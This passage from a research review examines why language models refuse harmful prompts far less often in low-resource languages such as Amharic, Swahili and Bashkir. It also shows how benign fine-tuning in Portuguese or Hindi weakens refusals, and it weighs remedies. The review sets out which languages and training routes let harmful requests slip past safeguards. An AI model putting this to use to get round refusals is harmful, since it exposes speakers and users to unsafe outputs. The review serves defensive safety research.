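| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 / 48.0 | 5.9 / 6.5 |

Gemma improved a lot with almost no downside. Llama still answered more than half of the harmful prompts, and without the target-language examples it did worse than before the change. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful prompts in Amharic rose from 4.4% to 32.2%, and Llama's rose from 9.8% to 32.3%. These are large relative gains, but both models still failed to refuse about two-thirds of the prompts.

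The remaining failures differ by model. In Gemma, 94% of them were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, better recognition of harm wouldn't fix 68% of them, because the classifier had already labelled those prompts correctly and the model still didn't refuse after the program strengthened the signal.

These results are good evidence that models can detect at least some harmful content in low-resource languages, but they don't show that models understand the requests well. The harmless prompts are ordinary instructions from a general dataset, so they differ from the harmful ones in subject as well as in harm. A model could separate the two groups by recognising a few crime-related words. Pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject, as with the two questions about email accounts, would be a harder test.

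The experiment also counts refusals rather than harmful answers. If Qwen replied to a harmful Amharic request with nonsense, it would appear to have recognised the harm but failed to act on it, although it may just be unable to write Amharic.

### A weak link to English refusals

As "Prompts written by native speakers, and what local content adds" describes, Oppong and colleagues found that in nearly every case, less than 10% of the difference between harmful and safe English prompts also appears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. They conclude that prompts in these languages mostly fail to trigger the refusals that models learned in English.

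This is consistent with Aziz and colleagues' findings because the two groups measured different things. Suppose that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5, and that harmful prompts average 10 in English and −2 in Amharic, while harmless ones average 0 in English and −3 in Amharic.

- The Amharic difference is 1 and the English difference is 10, so Amharic retains 10% of the signal, a result like those of Oppong and colleagues.
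- If individual Amharic scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a random harmful prompt still scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time, a result like those of Aziz and colleagues.
- The model refuses none of the Amharic prompts, because they all score far below 5.

A small difference can therefore be reliable and still not affect the model's behaviour, so both groups could be right about the same model.

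Some disagreement remains. Oppong and colleagues report negative values for Amharic in Llama (−7.4%) and for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 (both about −1%), meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. Aziz and colleagues, however, found that harmful prompts usually scored higher in these languages.

The two groups used different prompts, and Oppong and colleagues derived their direction from English alone. The groups also measured Llama at different depths. Depth is unlikely to explain the results for Qwen, since one group measured at layer 15 and the other at layer 16. Running both measurements on the same prompts would show whether the prompts are responsible.

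The refusal rates are even further apart. Aziz and colleagues used a model judge, which classified Llama's responses to 38.6% of harmful Swahili prompts as refusals. Oppong and colleagues estimated the probability of a standard refusal in Swahili at about 0.2%, averaged over their models. That estimate doesn't count refusals phrased differently, and their prompts may also have been milder.

Native speakers who read the models' answers for Oppong and colleagues found both kinds of failure. Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it had clearly understood the request. Other answers suggest the model could hardly process the language. Some Twi answers repeated the prompt or inserted Bible verses, and Qwen2.5 sometimes replied to Amharic prompts with garbled script or switched to Chinese or Japanese.

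The link to English may also be stronger in some low-resource languages than in others. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B in English and three low-resource languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal signal lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

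Ivanova also found that the signals for Bashkir and Tajik best matched the English signal at layers other than the one used for English. Measuring at a single layer, as Oppong and colleagues did for their main figures, can therefore miss part of a signal. Google's service translated the prompts, and Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the target languages, so some of the compliance in Bashkir may come from poor translations.

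One explanation is unlikely to fit every model. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), Upadhyaya and Sikdar studied eight better-resourced languages and found that Llama and Qwen process safety and the language of the prompt in closely related ways, while Gemma keeps them mostly separate. Changing the safety signal sometimes also changed the language of the answer. This might help explain why refusal training can make a model switch to English, although Upadhyaya and Sikdar didn't test training.

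### What the two explanations mean for new data

If a model already detects harm in Swahili but rarely refuses, a small amount of accurate data may help a lot. A native speaker working at the pace of the human review for MSafeTemp could check the 64 examples that Aziz and colleagues used per language in about 50 minutes. Examples from one low-resource language also worked for others. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.91 both in the language that supplied the examples and in the other low-resource languages. For Llama, it dropped from 0.80 in the language that supplied the examples to 0.63 in the others.

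However, those examples were used to adjust a classifier, not to train the model. A few dozen training examples may not work as well, though reward-gap optimisation achieved good results with 100 pairs per language, which suggests that small sets can be enough.

If prompts in a language hardly connect to the model's existing refusals, training on thousands more refusals may teach the model little beyond set phrases. The developer would do better to start with ordinary text and conversations in that language, or with a method that brings the internal vectors for different languages closer together. Oppong and colleagues report only correlations, which can't show that this would work. The models also split Amharic words into many small pieces, which may distort the measurements.

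A developer can get a rough idea of which problem a model has without looking at its activations. A native speaker writes 50 harmful prompts and 50 harmless counterparts, then reads the model's answers. If the model answers the harmless prompts well but also complies with the harmful ones, more safety data should help. If its answers to both are garbled, it needs more training in the language first.

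### Perfect translations that still fail

Translation errors are the easiest part of the gap to blame on data. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* estimates how much they matter in MultiJail. The project collected 1.9 million responses and separated the possible causes of failure with a statistical model from educational testing:

P(safe response) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

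Here θ is the AI model's general level of safety, and δ adjusts that level for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ is the logistic function from earlier.

τ should capture any mistranslation that affects safety. Across languages, the correlation between τ and automatic translation scores was about −0.10, so those scores explain about 1% of the variation in τ. The correlation with native speakers' ratings of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali was even weaker, at −0.01.

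Bad translations did raise τ, which averaged 0.58 for the 40 translations that the speakers rated as poor or unintelligible and about 0.13 for good ones. If α is 1, that difference would lower a 95% chance of a safe response to about 92%. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme values. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". This label flip, from harmful to harmless, makes the model's score on that prompt meaningless in that language.

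The correlation is low partly because only 4% of the rated translations were poor. A hastily translated dataset in Igbo could have many more. The native speakers also didn't rate Swahili or Javanese, the two languages with the largest share of unusually difficult prompts. Above all, the study measured translation quality in test prompts rather than in training data, so its results don't contradict the experiment for LionGuard 2, in which poor Tamil translations in the training data made a guard model much worse.

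To look for other causes, native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some prompts mentioned mainly American things, such as the FBI, Social Security numbers or particular racial slurs. In five of the 12, the wording seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English, even though the meaning was the same.

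Localisation might help with these 12, but the other 18 have no obvious explanation. The speakers also didn't examine perfect translations with ordinary values of τ. If 40% of those also mention American institutions, the mismatches explain nothing. The paper treats culture as a plausible but unproven cause, and 30 examples can't support a stronger claim.

τ also tended to be higher for prompts about theft and weapons than for prompts about discrimination. A developer who can afford only a few hundred extra prompts could start with the harm categories where the model's results in the target language are furthest behind its English results.

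### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Developers often fine-tune a model on ordinary instructions to improve its Hindi or Tagalog, and this can undo some of its safety training. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in six small models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They generated 1,000 harmless English examples, checked by hand that none touched on safety, and translated them into eight languages.

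They trained a separate copy of each model on each language, repeated every run three times, and tested the trained models on 440 harmful prompts. Google's translation service translated the prompts, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that three of the models complied with, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training language | Tested in English | Tested in the training language |
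|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2 / 65.5 | Same test |
| | Portuguese | 30.2 / 72.0 | 17.7 / 60.3 |
| | Hindi | 30.2 / 76.8 | 16.6 / 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 34.5 / 38.4 | Same test |
| | Portuguese | 34.5 / 49.5 | 13.2 / 25.8 |
| | Hindi | 34.5 / 50.5 | 23.0 / 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | English | 83.2 / 69.8 | Same test |
| | Portuguese | 83.2 / 72.5 | 65.7 / 43.0 |
| | Hindi | 83.2 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 4.8 |

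Gemma-3-4B, a bigger model, had the largest relative increase, complying with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese after training on harmless Portuguese examples. A copy trained in English hardly changed when tested in English. A developer who had tried only English would have concluded that this kind of fine-tuning was safe.

This training can make a model safer or less safe. Qwen3-0.6B complied with harmful requests less often after training on any of the languages in the table, but it also followed fewer harmless instructions, so it may just have become a worse model. After training on Hindi, Llama became safer in Hindi but less safe in English.

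Hawkins and colleagues used fairly aggressive training settings. With gentler ones, training Gemma-3-1B on Portuguese raised its compliance in English only to 36.8%, but still more than doubled its compliance in Portuguese, to 42.5%.

In the smallest Gemma and Llama models, compliance in the training language tended to rise more for languages with more online text. Training in Irish, which had the least online text, was the only training that didn't sharply increase compliance in Gemma-3-1B. But 17% of a sample of the Irish training translations were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in the other languages, so the lower compliance may come from bad data or the model's weak Irish rather than from stronger refusals. The results also don't show what would happen in Yoruba, which wasn't one of the nine languages.

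### When to add the safety data

All six models had safety training before Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned them, so safety training before language adaptation isn't enough by itself. A developer who wants to improve a model's Hausa should probably add safety data after the Hausa training or mix it into the Hausa data. None of these studies compares the orders directly. A fair test would be to train three copies of a model on the same Hausa and safety data, with the safety examples coming before, among or after the Hausa examples.

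Filtering the training data can also limit the damage during adaptation. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the examples that change a model's weights most also do the most harm to its safety. Leaving those examples out preserved more of the safety training, with competitive results on the new task. This may work less well for a new language, where the examples that change the model most could also teach it the most.

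Another option is to merge the adapted model with the original by combining their weights. *BYOL* (2026), which adapts models to low-resource languages, reports that merging helps preserve the original model's behaviour on bias and toxicity but is unlikely to make the merged model safe in several languages. It recommends more safety data in each language, including examples from the communities that speak it.

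Open models are usually modified after release. A company might adapt one to Swahili, and a clinic might then fine-tune it on medical questions. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that safety losses accumulate over such steps and that most protective methods address only one. The original developer can help by publishing a small, carefully checked set of Swahili refusals and harmless counterparts with the model. The clinic could then mix these examples into its training data, but it would need separate prompts to test the result.
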